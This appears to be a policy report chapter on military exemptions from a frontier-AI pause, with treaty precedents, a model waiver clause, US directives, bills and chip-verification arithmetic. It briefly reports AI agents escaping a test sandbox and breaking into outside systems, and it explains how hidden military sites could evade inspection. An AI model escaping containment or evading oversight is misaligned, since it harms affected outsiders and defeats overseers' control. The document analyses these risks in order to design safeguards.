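The Mine Ban Treaty of 1997 forbids its members to use, make, stockpile or transfer antipersonnel mines "under any circumstances". They may keep only the few they need to train people to find and clear mines. No country may join with reservations. Armies are the main users of mines, so a general military exemption would have left almost nothing for the treaty to ban.

During the negotiations for the 1997 Mine Ban Treaty, the United States asked for an exception for Korea, where minefields help defend the South against an invasion. The other governments refused and the United States stayed out, as did Russia, China, India and both Koreas. But more than 160 countries joined, and they have destroyed over 55 million stockpiled mines.

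The treaty also influenced American policy for a time. In 2014 President Barack Obama adopted its main rules everywhere except on the Korean peninsula, which was roughly the exception the United States had asked for. Trump cancelled that policy in 2020. President Joe Biden restored it in 2022 but approved sending mines to Ukraine in 2024. A country that follows a treaty voluntarily can write its own exemption, but its policy can also change after every election.

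In 2025, Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland gave notice that they would leave the treaty. All five border Russia, which never joined, and they said its invasion of Ukraine had made their position more dangerous. Their withdrawals took effect between December 2025 and February 2026. Ukraine announced that it was suspending its obligations, although the treaty has no procedure for suspension and does not let a country at war leave until the war ends.

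An exception for border defences might have kept these countries in the treaty. It might also have allowed dozens of others to keep their mines, since many governments distrust a neighbour. The treaty lost about 3 percent of its members after more than 25 years, which is a modest loss for such a strict rule. But these countries left when they felt they might need mines, which is when the ban was meant to matter.

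Mines resemble small autonomous weapons more than they resemble frontier models. They are cheap, many countries can make them, and each country that gives them up makes some civilians safer even if other countries keep them. A pause on frontier development depends on far fewer countries. If 160 countries joined but the United States and China did not, most of the work would continue.

### Coverage and membership

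An exemption reduces how much of each member's activity a rule covers, but it may attract more members. Suppose ten countries have AI industries of equal size, and military work makes up 10 percent of each. If six countries would accept a pause with no exemption, the pause covers 60 percent of all AI work. If all ten would join with a military exemption, it covers 90 percent. If military work exceeded 40 percent of the total, the pause with the exemption would cover less AI work than the one without it.

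Counting projects can give the opposite answer. Suppose each of the ten countries has one civilian and one military project, and any of these projects could cause a disaster. Without an exemption, the four countries that stay out keep both projects, so eight continue. With the exemption, all ten countries join but keep their military projects, so ten continue. A drafter therefore has to know which kind of harm the pause is meant to prevent before offering an exemption to attract members.

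The exchange may also fail, as it did with the United States at Kyoto. Governments have other ways to attract members. Every country joined the Montreal Protocol, which has no general military exemption. Substitutes for most of the chemicals it restricts were becoming available, rich countries paid many of poorer countries' costs, and members restricted trade in the chemicals with countries outside the treaty. Members of an AI agreement could similarly restrict sales of advanced chips to countries that refused to join.

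Reciprocity can also make strict rules acceptable, because a government need not fear being the only one to follow them. In 1992, the US Congress included a reciprocity clause in a law on nuclear tests. The law allowed at most 15 more underground tests, no more than five a year, and banned them after September 1996 unless another country tested. The United States conducted none of the 15 tests. India and Pakistan tested in 1998, which lifted the ban under its own terms, but the United States did not resume testing.

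That clause depended on a nuclear test, which instruments can detect from thousands of kilometres away. Nobody can detect a training run that way, so a reciprocity clause for AI needs a different trigger, such as an agreement with inspections. The trigger should also name the countries that matter. Under the 1992 law, a test by any country would have freed the United States to test, even if Russia and China had kept to their limits.

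### The Pentagon's ban on DeepSeek

A US law restricting the Pentagon's use of AI already contains a waiver for military use. The defence authorisation act for 2026 requires the Pentagon to remove AI made by the Chinese company DeepSeek, or by the related investment firm High Flyer, from its systems and devices, and bars contractors from using that AI in their work for the Pentagon. The full text is in AGORA, a database of AI laws, as *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1532*.

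The Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* describes the ban as also covering AI from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea in general. The Act's text is narrower, because it only requires the defence secretary to "consider" guidance that would exclude AI from other companies from those countries.

The secretary may waive the ban case by case if a waiver is necessary for scientific research, for testing or analysis that national security requires, for counterterrorism and "other operational military activities", or for "mission critical functions". The last two categories could cover almost anything the department does. The secretary must also take whatever steps he or she considers necessary to reduce the risks.

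The waiver has no end date, no cap, and no requirement to tell Congress. The secretary decides alone, at the request of the secretary's own staff. These omissions may do little harm here, because the ban exists to protect the Pentagon from foreign spying and faulty software, so the department itself would suffer from careless waivers. The same wording would be much riskier in a law that protects people outside the department, such as a ban on using AI to monitor citizens, because those people would bear the risk of each waiver while the secretary got the benefit.

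### A model clause

The following clause is for an American law that pauses the training of frontier models above a compute threshold. "The Regulator" is the civilian agency that enforces the pause.

> (1) The pause applies to every federal department and agency, including the armed forces and intelligence agencies, and to their contractors.
>
> (2) The Regulator may waive the pause for one defence project at a time. The Secretary of Defense must sign the application and show that a specific military task requires the project and that no existing model can do that task.
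>
> (3) Before deciding, the Regulator must obtain a written assessment from experts who hold security clearances and do not work for the Department of Defense or its suppliers. The Regulator may not grant a waiver if the experts find a material risk of loss of control.
>
> (4) Each waiver must name the site and the maximum training computation. It ends 12 months after signature. All waivers together may not allow more than [number] operations a year.
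>
> (5) The experts may inspect the project at any time and order it to stop.
>
> (6) The Regulator may renew a waiver once. Any further renewal requires an Act of Congress.
>
> (7) Within 14 days of each decision, the Regulator must send the application, assessment and decision to the responsible committees of Congress, with a classified annex if necessary. Each year it must publish the number of waivers requested, granted and refused, and the computation used.
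>
> (8) If [named countries] agree to stop the same training by their own armed forces and to accept inspections, all waivers end 90 days after the agreement takes effect.
>
> (9) Only the Court of Appeals for the District of Columbia Circuit may hear a challenge to a waiver. It may examine classified evidence in private.

The first paragraph names the government because US courts may otherwise presume that the pause does not bind it. The pause then covers the armed forces like everyone else, and they need a reason to be exempted, as halon users did.

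The test in paragraph 2 comes from the Montreal Protocol's rules on alternatives and existing stocks. It lets the military keep using the models it has, but wanting a better model is not enough to get a waiver. The defence secretary signs the application, so that someone senior answers for its accuracy, and a civilian agency decides whether to grant it. Hegseth filled both roles when he made his finding on Gulf oil.

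Paragraph 3 requires technical advice, which the White House did without when it exempted the coal plants. It also forbids some waivers altogether, as the Clean Water Act does for toxic discharges. Without that limit, the clause could permit the project that the pause is meant to prevent. The phrase "material risk" leaves the experts some judgment, and a legislature that wanted a stricter rule could write "any credible risk" instead.

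The 12 months start at signature to prevent the kind of postponement that happened with the coal plants. Congress should set the cap close to the amount of training the military and its contractors did for defence before the pause. This would keep idle commercial laboratories from moving into defence work and give rival governments less reason to fear a sudden military build-up. If the military had trained almost nothing itself, the cap would be close to zero, and Congress would have to decide whether it wanted that. A fixed cap permits more capable models as engineers learn to use computation more efficiently, so Congress should review it every year.

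The workers at Groom Lake could no longer enforce the law because the evidence was secret. Under paragraph 5, experts who can see the evidence can act on it themselves. Armed forces will object to letting outsiders stop a military project. Congress could respond by letting the secretary appeal to the Regulator within days, but the project should remain stopped until the appeal is decided.

The renewal rule is meant to prevent another series of nearly identical yearly letters. Congress cannot cancel individual waivers by a simple vote, because the Supreme Court ruled out such vetoes in *INS v. Chadha* (1983). It can, however, make waivers expire unless it passes a new law to renew them, but a divided Congress could then let a useful project lapse by accident. The published totals let outsiders see whether waivers are becoming routine while revealing little about any single project. Under Kyoto,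 outsiders could not track military fuel in this way because they lacked the information.

The reciprocity paragraph takes effect when an agreement starts. It does not require the president to certify that rivals have stopped, because a president who wanted to keep the waivers could refuse. Foreign governments can also read the paragraph and see what they would gain by accepting limits.

The clause's last paragraph avoids the kind of dispute over jurisdiction that ended a challenge to the Gulf exemption. It is the clause's weakest protection, because few people could prove that a secret project threatens them, and the government could still claim the state secrets privilege. A president who can dismiss the Regulator could also get a first waiver and one renewal from a more willing replacement, but after two years at most, the project would need a vote in Congress.

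## Rules for military AI in place of the ban

A military exempt from an AI restriction still has rules to follow. In the United States, most rules for military AI are Pentagon policy, which the defence secretary or the president can rewrite without congressional approval. Several bills would turn some of that policy into law. Treaties and suppliers' contracts add other limits, but outsiders can seldom check whether the military respects them.

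### Directive 3000.09

The main American rule on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, which the Defense Department issued to itself in 2012 and revised in January 2023. It does not ban any particular weapon. Michael Horowitz, who ran the office in charge of the revision, said at the time that it "lays out requirements" instead (Breaking Defense, 2023).

The requirements depend on how much a weapon does by itself. An autonomous weapon chooses its own targets. An operator-supervised weapon also chooses its own targets, but a person watches and can stop it. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has chosen.

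Senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before the department develops it and again before fielding it. Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from this review, and so are supervised systems that defend bases and ships against attacks too fast for people to handle. The deputy defence secretary can waive the review if the military need is urgent.

Before the 2023 revision, *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, from the Washington think tank Center for Strategic and International Studies, pointed out that the policy never uses the phrase "human in the loop" and that it exempts cyber weapons. The revision kept that exemption, so a military version of the agents that broke into Hugging Face would not need the senior review.

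The directive's central requirement is that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* explains that this phrase has no agreed definition. American diplomats told the UN in 2016 that the phrase was deliberately vague because the right level of judgment varies with the circumstances.

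"Specific target group" is a loose term too. Suppose a commander sends a drone swarm against a particular formation of tanks, and the tanks scatter before the drones arrive. Just Security asks whether the drones may then search the area for tanks that supposedly belonged to the formation. If they may, the software decides which vehicles to attack, but the Pentagon could still call the swarm semi-autonomous and skip the review.

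The department polices its own compliance with the directive. It has an uneven record with a weaker policy, a 2021 memo that set out six tenets of "responsible AI", including real-time monitoring. In October 2026 the Government Accountability Office published a survey of officials on 10 of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that officials on four of the 10 projects said their project's requirements did not align with the tenets, and officials on three did not know whether anyone would monitor the system after deployment.

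Some of those projects were at an early stage, and most teams had taken at least the first steps. But the office that teaches staff about the tenets had filled only three of its 10 posts by February, and the Pentagon was unlikely to fill the rest. Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, told KJZZ that the tenets are "a memo" and not a department instruction. Directive 3000.09 has more force, so the survey cannot show how well the department follows the directive.

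### NSPM-11

President Trump's memorandum of 5 June 2026, NSPM-11, replaced President Biden's memorandum of October 2024 and the guidance issued under it. That guidance listed forbidden uses of AI. For example, agencies could not remove the human in the loop from actions critical to a president's nuclear decisions, or track people solely because they had exercised their constitutional rights. They also could not infer someone's emotional state from data about that person without a lawful and justified reason, such as the health of consenting staff.

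The new memorandum has a much shorter list of prohibitions. National security agencies may not use AI to censor free speech, embed ideological bias or conduct "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance". The last prohibition adds little, because unlawful surveillance was already illegal. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, says the memorandum pays "lip service" to constitutional rights (*White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI*, 2026).

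NSPM-11 also requires agencies to make sure that their AI is reliable and controllable, which it defines as being able to monitor a system and correct it. It gave the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies 120 days to propose standard testing methods. Agency heads are responsible for compliance, and under its final clause, the memorandum creates no right that anyone can enforce in court. Another president could cancel it unilaterally, as Trump did with Biden's memorandum.

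The memorandum gave Defence Secretary Hegseth 90 days, until 3 September, to update Directive 3000.09. A week after the memorandum came out, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to Hegseth that a rapid rewrite could endanger American troops and allies. Gallego asked what the Pentagon would do to reduce the risk if the new version shortened testing or limited commanders' judgment.

News coverage up to early December does not appear to mention a new version, so it is unclear whether Hegseth has issued the update or what it says. The department could have adopted one without publishing it, as it did in April with its doctrine on choosing targets, according to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report. The doctrine is not classified, but the public can read only the 2018 edition. The new edition describes future systems in which "AI initiates actions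 with human monitoring", and says that American forces may have to adopt fully autonomous systems. The Pentagon told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions.

The secretary must now review Directive 3000.09 every year. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* notes that these reviews had no fixed schedule before. Annual reviews suit a technology that changes this fast, but they also give each secretary a yearly chance to loosen the rules. A legislator who exempts the military because the directive already governs its weapons should therefore write the parts that matter into the statute. A reference to the directive "as amended" would let the Pentagon change the conditions of its own exemption.

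### Three bills

Congress has so far concentrated on finding out what the Pentagon does. For example, AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061* concerns notice to Congress of waivers under Directive 3000.09. Three newer bills would limit what the Pentagon may do. The first is Senator Elissa Slotkin's S. 4113, which Congress Docket summarises. The second is the *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* (SAM AI Act), which Senator Kirsten Gillibrand introduced on 2 June. The third is the Senate's defence authorisation bill for fiscal 2027, which Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) describes.

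| | Slotkin's bill | SAM AI Act | Senate defence bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | AI may not carry out a launch or detonation | AI may not select targets or carry out a launch or detonation | AI may not decide to start a launch or detonation |
| People in the US | No monitoring, tracking, profiling or targeting without a legal basis specific to the person | No tracking, risk scores, watchlists or similar analysis of US persons, with exceptions | No monitoring, tracking, profiling or targeting, in less specific terms |
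| Autonomous weapons | No lethal force without appropriate human judgment and supervision | No development, purchase or use outside a short list | Human judgment, supervision and a way to stop the weapon |
| Who may approve other autonomous weapons | The defence secretary, for a year at a time | Congress, for three years | Senior Pentagon officials, as now |

All three would bind the Defense Department, which includes the NSA. The SAM AI Act does not mention the CIA or the border police, so those agencies could still do the domestic analysis that the act bars the military from doing.

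Slotkin's bill allows no waiver for nuclear weapons or surveillance. To grant one for an autonomous weapon, the secretary would have to certify that national security circumstances are extraordinary and that the weapon makes errors no more often than trained people under the same conditions. This test is sensible for a single decision, but the total number of mistakes also depends on the number of decisions, so the certification should state how often the military expects to use the weapon.

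Gillibrand's bill is much stricter, although it borrows most of its categories from Directive 3000.09. It would permit, with conditions, roughly the same kinds of weapon that can skip the Pentagon's senior review today. Supervised systems could defend a base or ship against missiles, drones and other objects, but could not target people. For any other autonomous weapon, the secretary would have to explain to Congress why a semi-autonomous one could not do the job, and Congress would have to pass a joint resolution that names the weapon and its mission. A joint resolution needs the president's signature like any other law.

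The wording leaves a gap at the development stage. The bill forbids the department to "develop" such a weapon and lets the secretary request permission to develop one, but it requires the resolution only before the weapon is "fielded". The Pentagon could argue that it may start development as soon as it sends the request. A drafter can prevent this by writing "developed, procured or fielded" in both places.

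The SAM AI Act also covers AI that is not a weapon. Before the military uses AI to recommend targets or to support cyberattacks, an under secretary or the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs would have to confirm in writing that the department has tested it under realistic conditions and has a way to shut it down. The department would tell Congress 15 days in advance, or within 48 hours afterwards in extraordinary circumstances.

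The U.S. Senate text would also require contractors that supply frontier models to report thefts of model weights within 72 hours and newly discovered deceptive behaviour or unauthorised actions within seven days. They would also have to report incidents that the secretary considers important enough for timely notice, but the text sets no deadline for these. It contains no penalties, so Congress would have to enforce it through hearings and the defence budget.

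The Senate defence bill is the weakest of the three on autonomous weapons but has the best chance of becoming law. It largely follows a bill by two senior Democrats, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, and the committee's Republican majority accepted it. It endorses lethal autonomous weapons and urges the department to "maximize uses" of the technology.

In return, a weapon would need a fail-safe that allows manual control and would have to record how it selected targets. Such records would have helped the lawmakers who asked whether AI played a part in the strike on the Iranian school. The department would also keep a register of failures and near misses. The Pentagon's independent testing office would check that weapons work as expected against an enemy that adapts, but the latest budget request would cut the office's funding by two-thirds.

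The House committee's version would extend limits on autonomous weapons to mission planning and target selection, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. The limits would then cover programs that draw up target lists for an officer to approve, which rules on autonomous weapons alone do not cover.

None of these limits was law in early December 2026. Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026) reports that the House passed its defence bill by 216 votes to 212 in July. A Senate motion to open debate got 50 votes that month, 10 short of the 60 it needed. Staff of the two armed services committees were still negotiating a compromise in November.

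All unfinished bills, including Slotkin's and Gillibrand's, expire on 3 January 2027. Democrats won both chambers in the November elections, and Reed, who helped write the compromise's AI limits, is in line to chair the Senate committee. If the compromise fails, he would lead the work on the next version, which Trump could veto.

### Weapons reviews and the UN talks

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty, requires a state that develops or acquires any new weapon, with or without AI, to determine whether international law would forbid its use in some or all circumstances. The bans themselves come from other laws of war, such as the rule against weapons that cannot distinguish soldiers from civilians.

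More than 170 states have joined the protocol, including Russia and China. The United States has not, but Pentagon policy requires legal reviews of weapons anyway. Each state reviews its own weapons and does not have to publish the results. No international body checks whether the reviews take place.

Unlike a rifle, a targeting program can behave differently after an update, so lawyers need a rule for when to review it again. Governments also disagree about whether software that only advises an officer is a "means or method of warfare" that needs a review. A drafter who relies on Article 36 in place of a civilian rule can settle both points in national law by listing the kinds of software that need a review and the changes that require a new one.

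The time allowed for a review also matters. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* reports that in September 2026 Hegseth told the department that legal reviews of counter-drone weapons should take no more than 10 days after the lawyers receive the necessary information. That may be plenty of time to review a gun that a soldier aims at a drone, but it is very little for a system that decides by itself which aircraft are hostile, unless the testers have already answered the lawyers' questions.

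A treaty on autonomous weapons could set common limits, but it is years away. Governments agreed in 2013 to discuss these weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. In 2023 the UN's New Agenda for Peace called for a binding ban on fully autonomous weapons by 2026. The November review conference missed that target and gave an expert group two more years. Just Security attributes the slow progress partly to disagreement over definitions. Governments would have to settle whether the scattered-tanks swarm is autonomous, for example, before they could agree on whether to ban it.

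States that want a treaty sooner could negotiate outside the convention, which works by consensus. The UN General Assembly can start negotiations by majority vote, and 166 countries voted for a resolution on autonomous weapons there in December 2024. States could also meet outside the UN, as the founders of the Mine Ban Treaty did. The United States, Russia and Israel would probably stay out. A treaty could still protect civilians from its members' weapons and might make such weapons less acceptable in other countries. But it would not bind the armed forces that are furthest ahead, so the American exemption would remain as wide as before.

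### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

A supplier can limit military use through its contract. It can refuse to sell for certain purposes, train the model to decline certain requests, or keep control of the servers. Anthropic used such limits until early 2026.

On 9 January Hegseth ordered the Pentagon to require suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their models, according to the Arms Control Association. The Pentagon then asked Anthropic to change its contract. The company refused to drop its safeguards against use for mass surveillance inside the United States and for fully autonomous weapons.

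When the talks failed at the end of February, Trump told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products and Hegseth announced that he would designate the company a supply-chain risk. The law created that label for suppliers that an adversary might use to sabotage or spy on government systems. Besides threatening Anthropic's own contract, the designation might force other defence contractors to stop using its models in their Pentagon work.

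Anthropic filed two lawsuits on 9 March, because the government had relied on two statutes that send challenges to different courts. On 26 March a federal judge in California, Rita Lin, blocked Trump's order and one of the designations. She found that the government had probably punished the company for its public criticism. On 8 April a federal appeals court in Washington refused to suspend the other designation while it considered the case. The Pentagon could therefore keep excluding Anthropic, but civilian agencies could use its models again. Neither ruling finally decided whether the designations were lawful.

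NSPM-11 then made the Pentagon's position general policy. Contracts must ensure that no company can disable an AI system that troops depend on, or prevent its use. The memorandum also orders an end to contracts with uncooperative companies. Waivers from this order can last up to a year, and agencies report them to two White House advisers, not to Congress. *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (Barbee-Garrett, Crawford and colleagues, 2026) reads the order as applying to companies that want to limit how the government uses their products.

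The Pentagon has a good argument that a company should not decide military policy. Voters can remove a president but not Anthropic's chief executive. A commander who had to ask a supplier whether its terms allowed an operation might lose time and would have to reveal the plan. A supplier could also change its terms during a war. If suppliers had different rules, an army's options might depend on whose model it had bought.

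Anthropic's best reply is that no one else had set the limit. An "any lawful use" standard forbids only what the law forbids, and in early 2026 the law left both autonomous weapons and mass surveillance largely open. Directive 3000.09 did not ban any weapon. American agencies can buy location records and other personal data from brokers, often without a warrant, and AI makes it much easier to combine them into a profile of each person. Gillibrand's bill would forbid the military from using AI on purchased data when the main purpose is to get around legal protections, which suggests that she thought existing law was too weak. Anthropic also knew its model's faults better than the customer did, so its judgment that the model was not ready for autonomous weapons deserved some weight.

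A company interferes with military policy much less by refusing to sell for a certain purpose than by keeping a hidden power to switch the system off. After a refusal, the Pentagon can go to another supplier or build its own model. If a company cuts off a working system during a battle, soldiers may die before anyone can replace it. Legislators could ban remote shutdowns without government consent and still let companies decline particular uses in advance. Barbee-Garrett and colleagues read NSPM-11 as treating both shutdowns and refusals as reasons to end a contract.

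Even where supplier terms survive, they are a weak substitute for law. They bind only the customer who signed them, and a company can rarely see how an agency uses its model on a classified network. Mondaq notes that a ban on military use in a supplier's terms still applies unless the supplier waives it, but expects such terms to become harder to maintain as defence customers ask for more access. An army can also download an open model, whose developer has no practical way to enforce its terms.

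### OpenAI's principles

OpenAI reached an agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic. On 8 July 2026, it published principles for its national security work. Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026) quotes three uses that OpenAI's Pentagon contracts exclude: mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and "high-stakes automated decisions". The first two are nearly the same as Anthropic's limits.

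The Pentagon may have accepted the limits because of their wording. The contract language that OpenAI published at the end of February bars the company's system from independently directing autonomous weapons where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. The Pentagon writes the department policy, so it could narrow this limit by revising Directive 3000.09. The July principles state the exclusion without that condition, but if the contracts still contain it, the promise is much weaker than it sounds.

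The verb "direct" also allows much military work. A model can rank targets for an officer or write the code for a drone's guidance system without directing a weapon. Anthropic's limit had similar borderline cases, but the company wanted its own safeguards to apply regardless of the Pentagon's policy.

OpenAI says companies should help inform decisions about military AI, "not make them alone", and it supports legislation on the highest-risk military uses. Its statement does not settle which uses those are. If Congress passed the limits in the Senate defence bill, they would apply to every supplier's models and to those the Pentagon builds itself. A company could then no longer win a contract by offering looser terms than its rivals.

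### Civilian duties with no military counterpart

Most rules for military AI cover what a weapon may do, while the laws and bills on civilian frontier models cover how a developer finds and reports dangers in the model itself. The table compares the main civilian duties, some only proposed, with the closest rules for models the Pentagon trains for itself.

| Duty on civilian developers | Rule for the Pentagon now | Rule in the pending defence bills |
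|---|---|---|
| Publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk | None | None |
| Test frontier models for severe risks such as loss of control | General policy that AI must be controllable | Tests of high-risk uses before deployment |
| Admit outside auditors or assessors | None; the department tests its own systems | None |
| Report serious incidents to a civilian regulator | None | Notice to Congress (SAM AI Act) or an internal register (Senate defence bill) |
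| Obey a regulator's emergency order | None | None |
| Pay penalties for violations | None | None |

Some of these gaps are easy to defend. Fining the Pentagon, for example, would only move public money from one account to another. Secrecy is a reason not to publish a risk plan, but it doesn't justify keeping out assessors who have security clearances.

The largest gap is in the rules for testing. Under the SAM AI Act, a senior official must approve high-risk AI before "operational deployment", which the bill defines to exclude testing and experiments in a controlled environment. OpenAI's agents escaped during that kind of test. If the same thing happened in a Pentagon laboratory, the department would have to notify the armed services committees within seven days of discovering it, but the bill would not have required anyone to approve the experiment or check the sandbox beforehand. Nor would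 the department have to warn the company whose computers the agents had entered. A drafter worried about loss of control should require approval before training and testing above a compute threshold, and prompt warning to any outsider whose systems an escaped model reaches.

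## Checking a civilian ban when military sites are closed to inspectors

A military exemption makes a civilian ban harder to enforce even against companies. Suppose a country pauses the training of frontier models but lets its armed forces continue, and keeps inspectors out of military sites. An inspector visits a company that bought 100,000 AI chips and finds only 95,000. Without the exemption, the company would have to show the inspector the other 5,000 or explain what happened to them. Under the exemption, it can say that the missing chips are being used under a defence contract at an air base, which the inspector cannot enter.

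The company could also leave the chips where they are and relabel the work as military. A training run for a bank looks much like one for a defence ministry, so the inspector would have to rely on the contract, which the ministry may have classified.

Closing military sites to inspectors can make missing chips much weaker evidence of cheating. Suppose that 10 percent of companies cheat, and that chips are missing at 90 percent of those companies and, because of bookkeeping errors, at 5 percent of the honest ones. A company with missing chips then has a 67 percent chance of being a cheat. If half of the honest companies have sent chips to military sites, the chance falls to 16 percent, because most companies with missing chips now have an innocent explanation.

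Foreign governments also have difficulty checking a ban that exempts military sites. The exemption makes a new data centre on an army base lawful, when it would otherwise be evidence of cheating. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) proposes keeping AI data centres away from sensitive military facilities, because inspectors who came to count chips might learn other secrets there.

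### How large a closed site has to be

Whether a closed site matters depends on how quickly it can reach the compute threshold:

time = threshold ÷ (number of chips × useful operations per second per chip)

Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, can perform at most 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second. Training might use about 40 percent of that, or 4 × 10^14 operations a second. The table applies this figure to four sites.

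| Chips at the site | Time to 10^24 operations | Time to 10^25 | Time to 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9.5 months | 8 years | 79 years |
| 1,000 | 29 days | 9.5 months | 8 years |
| 5,000 | 6 days | 58 days | 19 months |
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 3 days | 29 days |

At the threshold of 10^26 operations used in California's SB 53, a base with 5,000 chips needs 19 months to complete a forbidden run, which gives an inspector or a yearly review some time to notice. At 10^24, the same base needs less than a week. To reach the threshold within a year, a site needs about 7,900 chips at 10^26 but only 79 at 10^24. Legislators who set a low threshold therefore cannot safely ignore even a small exempt site.

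Small sites are also the hardest to find. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, estimate that intelligence agencies could probably locate data centres with as few as about 10,000 H100s from their size, heat and power lines. They are unsure whether agencies could find sites with 1,000 chips, and expect great difficulty below 100. The 5,000 chips in the example draw about 3.5 megawatts before cooling, which could easily go unnoticed in the electricity use of a large base.

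The times in the table could be too long. Scher and colleagues assume a faster 8-bit format and chips running at 50 percent of their peak speed, which would let 5,000 chips reach 10^26 operations in under eight months. Their draft measures computing power in "H100-equivalents" because newer chips are faster still.

Better algorithms also reduce the computation needed to reach a given level of capability. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that this requirement has fallen threefold each year. At that rate, matching a model that takes 10^26 operations to train today would take about 1.1 × 10^25 in two years, and the base could do it in 64 days instead of 19 months. If the requirement fell sixfold each year, the base would need 16 days.

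A civilian ban would probably slow this progress, because most of the people working on it would have to stop. But an exempt laboratory could keep improving its algorithms without publishing them, and the civilian regulator would then not know how far to lower the threshold.

### Submarine fuel and nuclear safeguards

The closest precedent for an exempt military activity inside an inspected system is nuclear fuel for submarines. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, countries without nuclear weapons promise not to make any and accept inspections, called safeguards, by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) to check that nobody has diverted nuclear material to weapons. The treaty does not forbid other military uses of nuclear material, such as powering a submarine, although some submarine fuel would also work in a bomb.

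Paragraph 14 of the standard inspection agreement, which the IAEA published as *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972), covers nuclear material that a state wants to take out of safeguards for military use. The state must first tell the IAEA what the activity is. It must also confirm that the activity does not break any promise to use the material only peacefully, and that the material will not go into nuclear weapons or other explosive devices while safeguards are suspended.

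The state and the IAEA then make an arrangement that identifies, as far as possible, the period or circumstances in which safeguards will not apply. The state must keep the IAEA informed of the total quantity and composition of the unsafeguarded material. Safeguards resume as soon as the material returns to peaceful use.

The IAEA must agree to the arrangement, but its agreement covers only matters such as timing, procedure and reporting, and may not involve "any approval or classified knowledge of the military activity". The agency can therefore insist on knowing how much uranium the navy has, but it cannot refuse to agree because it thinks the submarine is unnecessary.

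Paragraph 14 is much narrower than the EU AI Act's military exclusion, which does not require an army to tell anyone how many exempt systems it has. But no country has completed a Paragraph 14 arrangement in more than half a century, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *IAEA ‘satisfied with the level of engagement’ in first report*. Canada came close to needing one in the late 1980s, when it planned a fleet of nuclear submarines, but it cancelled the programme.

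### Brazil, Australia and South Korea

Brazil told the IAEA in December 2021 that it wanted to begin talks (IAEA 2024). Its safeguards agreement, shared with Argentina, has its own version of paragraph 14. In a paper for a United Nations conference, Brazil described this as applying "special procedures" to the fuel, which suggests some checks would continue. The IAEA says its staff visited the relevant facilities and proposed measures that would protect sensitive information while giving assurance that no material was diverted. In May 2023 Brazil supplied preliminary information about the planned facilities. The two sides were still negotiating in November 2026.

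Australia's case is harder because its nuclear-powered submarines will run on weapons-grade uranium. Britain and the United States are helping it acquire eight of them under AUKUS, a 2021 pact. A critical paper that the IAEA circulated in 2024 put the amount of uranium at 4 tonnes, enough for 160 nuclear devices at 25 kilograms each. Another critical paper, circulated in 2023, gave a figure of "about two or more tonnes", so the amount is uncertain. Either amount would be far too large to leave out of the accounts.

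The three AUKUS governments have promised strong checks. The Australian Embassy and Permanent Mission to the United Nations, Vienna, writes in *Agenda item 11* (2026) that the IAEA will be able to confirm that Australia has not diverted declared material, misused declared facilities or hidden any nuclear activity. Inspectors have already taken environmental samples at relevant locations. The embassy also says that the pact allows Britain and the United States to transfer nuclear material only once Australia has its arrangement with the IAEA, so the exemption depends on the checks. Talks on this arrangement were still going on in June 2026.

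South Korea notified the IAEA in September 2026 that it also wanted an arrangement. It plans to launch its first nuclear-powered submarine in the mid-2030s, using uranium enriched to at most 20 percent, well below the 90 percent typical of weapons. A South Korean official told the Korea JoongAng Daily that the main challenge was letting inspectors verify the fuel while protecting military secrets.

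Governments also disagree about who should approve these arrangements. According to VOA's *US backs IAEA authority to negotiate South Korean submarine safeguards*, China said in November that the IAEA's board and all its member states should decide how to monitor South Korea's fuel, while the United States said the agency already had the authority to negotiate. China has made similar objections to AUKUS. In the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *UK Right of Reply on behalf of AUKUS partners IAEA September 2026* (2026), Britain called China's complaints politically motivated and said Australia's arrangement would go to the board once it was ready.

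Rauf (2026), in *Addressing the Challenges of Nuclear Submarine Proliferation*, argues that all three programmes will exploit critical weaknesses in the treaty and its safeguards. The evidence so far supports the milder conclusion that paragraph 14 is untested. Nobody has diverted submarine fuel in these countries, but none of them has yet put a submarine into service with fuel outside normal safeguards.

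AI would be harder to bring back under inspection than uranium. When a submarine retires, inspectors can measure its fuel and compare the result with what went in. A chip that returns from a military site carries no reliable record of what it computed there, and an engineer can copy a finished model onto a few drives. An AI agreement would therefore need checks while the chips are in military hands. The United States and China, the two countries that matter most, would have to accept these checks, but the standard safeguards agreement has never bound either of them because both have nuclear weapons.

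### Counting chips and setting a ceiling

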